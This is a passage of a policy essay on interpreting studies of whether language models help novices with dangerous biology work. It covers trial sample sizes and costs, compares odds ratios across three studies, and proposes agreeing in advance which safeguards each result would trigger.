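A study is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision. After the 100-person study, there is a 59% chance that the chatbot adds nothing. If so, the department could save $4 million a year by removing the safeguards. A perfect study would therefore be worth about $2.4 million for each year that its answer stayed relevant, or about $1.2 million in total if the developer replaces the chatbot after six months.

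The wet-lab tasks would need a much larger trial. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power takes about 320 people per group with an ordinary two-sided test, or 640 in all. A one-sided test like the one in the 2025 trial would need about 250 per group. Ruling out a doubling takes more people. If models have no effect, a trial needs about 460 per group for an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the risk ratio will end below 2.

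The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people. A trial of 640 people would cost almost $8 million at the same rate, but it should cost less because most of the costs are fixed. Righetti puts the cost of two well-known sets of biology test questions at roughly $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Those tests are cheap to run again on each new model, but models now beat experts on most of them, so the tests can no longer rule out a danger.

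Timing is a separate problem, according to Righetti. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but a trial like this one takes months. He proposes a separate series of trials, about two a year, alongside the quick tests that companies run before each release. Each trial could cover several models and show whether the quick tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory. AI companies could pool the money, or government institutes could run the trials. RAND ran a trial of similar size for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges (RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

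Righetti's proposal depends on being able to reverse a release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. It cannot do that once people have downloaded the model, so releasing a downloadable model and waiting for the next scheduled trial means accepting the risk permanently. Righetti also excludes cases where the harm that could occur between trials would be intolerable or the next trial is too far off.

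Two trials a year of about 150 people would each have the same low power as the first. Combining them would help only partly, because each would test different models. The results for people working without models should change less from one trial to the next, so researchers could reuse some of them. If researchers knew that exactly 6.6% of novices succeed without models, about 140 people with models would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But they would know the rate only roughly, and new volunteers might be more or less able than the last group, so each trial would still need its own comparison group.

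A bigger repeat of the 2025 trial would also leave some important questions open, because it would again test novices working alone. Righetti thinks studies of expert teams will be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new. An official who mainly fears a trained group should not expect the next novice trial to answer that concern.

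### When other studies found an effect

Officials usually receive a null result alongside other evidence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult computer-based biology problems. Those with only internet access answered about 5% correctly, while those who could also use several 2025 language models answered about 17% correctly.

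Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. The gain is large by either measure, but a briefing should say "more than three times as many correct answers", because the accuracy rates were 17% and 5%, a ratio of 3.4.

The study has weaknesses that the interval does not account for. Ten people with no scientific background did the written tasks, and the researchers alternated them between conditions instead of assigning them at random. Participants knew when they had a model. On one of the eight sets of problems, those with models did no better (53% against 58%), perhaps because everyone had received the most important scientific paper.

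The abstract also makes a familiar mistake when it says that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The results section says only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, which could include participants who didn't mention the subject.

A second positive result comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". But if, say, 30% had succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 67% with models, a little over twice the success rate.

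Transformer also quotes the institute's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. That does not contradict the novice trial, where four people with models and five people without them completed all three core tasks.

| Study | Task | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems at a computer | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| AISI | Writing a laboratory protocol | 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |
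| Hong and colleagues | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 0.78 (0.2 to 3.0) |

The odds ratio for the laboratory tasks comes from the trial's counts. A mix of significant and nonsignificant results does not by itself show that the studies conflict, and the intervals for the first and last rows overlap slightly. One official might conclude that models probably help with everything because two studies found an effect and only one did not. Another might dismiss the written tests because the laboratory trial is more realistic.

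Comparing the estimates directly is more useful. On a log scale, the gap between 4.16 and 0.78 is about 2.3 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.02. This is an approximation because the laboratory trial had only nine successes, but it suggests that models helped much more with answering questions than with finishing the laboratory tasks. The studies also differed in their participants and time limits, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference.

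A briefing could put the evidence together like this:

Novices solving biology problems on a computer got about 17% of answers right with language models from 2025, compared with 5% without them. In a separate trial of laboratory work, 4 of 77 participants succeeded with models and 5 of 76 without, but the trial was too small to rule out that models double the success rate. Models seem to help more with written work than with laboratory work, though newer models may have narrowed the gap. Nobody has published a repeat of the laboratory trial.

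The positive result comes first because it is more precise. Reversing the order would be fair as long as both sets of numbers were included. Averaging the odds ratios would be misleading, because one is for a written test and the other is for a laboratory procedure, so the average would not apply to any actual task.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers and governments must either show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or strengthen the safeguards. The novice trial does not meet the first condition, because it does not rule out a doubling. But it gives officials some reason to choose moderate safeguards over drastic ones until better evidence arrives.

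### Agreeing in advance what each result would trigger

People easily explain away results they dislike, so officials, companies and researchers should decide how they will respond before anyone sees the data. OpenAI asked in 2024 how developers could set tripwire thresholds in advance. Parry and colleagues' method offers one way to start. If experts say beforehand that success rates of 25% with models and 5% without would more than double the risk, an official can decide whether a risk of that size would justify new restrictions.

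Suppose an official would act if models added at least 5 successes per 100 novices. Researchers plan a trial with 320 people in each group, and 21 of those without models succeed. The table shows what the official might have agreed to do for four possible results in the group with models.

| Successes with models (of 320) | Gain per 100 people (95% interval) | Verdict | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|---|
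| 21 | 0 (−4 to 4) | Evidence of no important effect | Keep the current safeguards and test the next generation of models |
| 32 | 3 (−1 to 8) | Inconclusive | Keep the current safeguards, start building stronger ones and run another trial within six months |
| 42 | 7 (2 to 11) | An effect that may matter | Turn on stronger safeguards while researchers repeat the trial |
| 64 | 13 (8 to 19) | An important effect | Turn on stronger safeguards and limit who can use the models |

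The second row separates building safeguards from using them. Righetti points out that filters against dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waits for a clear finding of danger will have nothing reliable to turn on. Early use also lets developers fix false alarms before they need the filters urgently. He suggests that companies decide both when to start building safeguards and when they must have them working. An inconclusive result could be enough reason to start building safeguards without being enough to require that they already work.

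The agreement should also cover results the table can't handle, such as a floor effect, where almost everyone in both groups fails. The official and the researchers could agree beforehand that fewer than ten successes in the group without models would make the trial inconclusive, even if the interval ended below 5. They should name the person who will decide this and publish the agreement, or file it with an independent body if the details are sensitive.

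New information may still justify a different action. For example, a later reanalysis might change what the result means, as it did for the novice trial. An official who departs from the agreed action should record the new evidence and the reason. The agreement should also expire, for example six months after the trial or when a model is released that does clearly better on the quick tests, whichever comes first.
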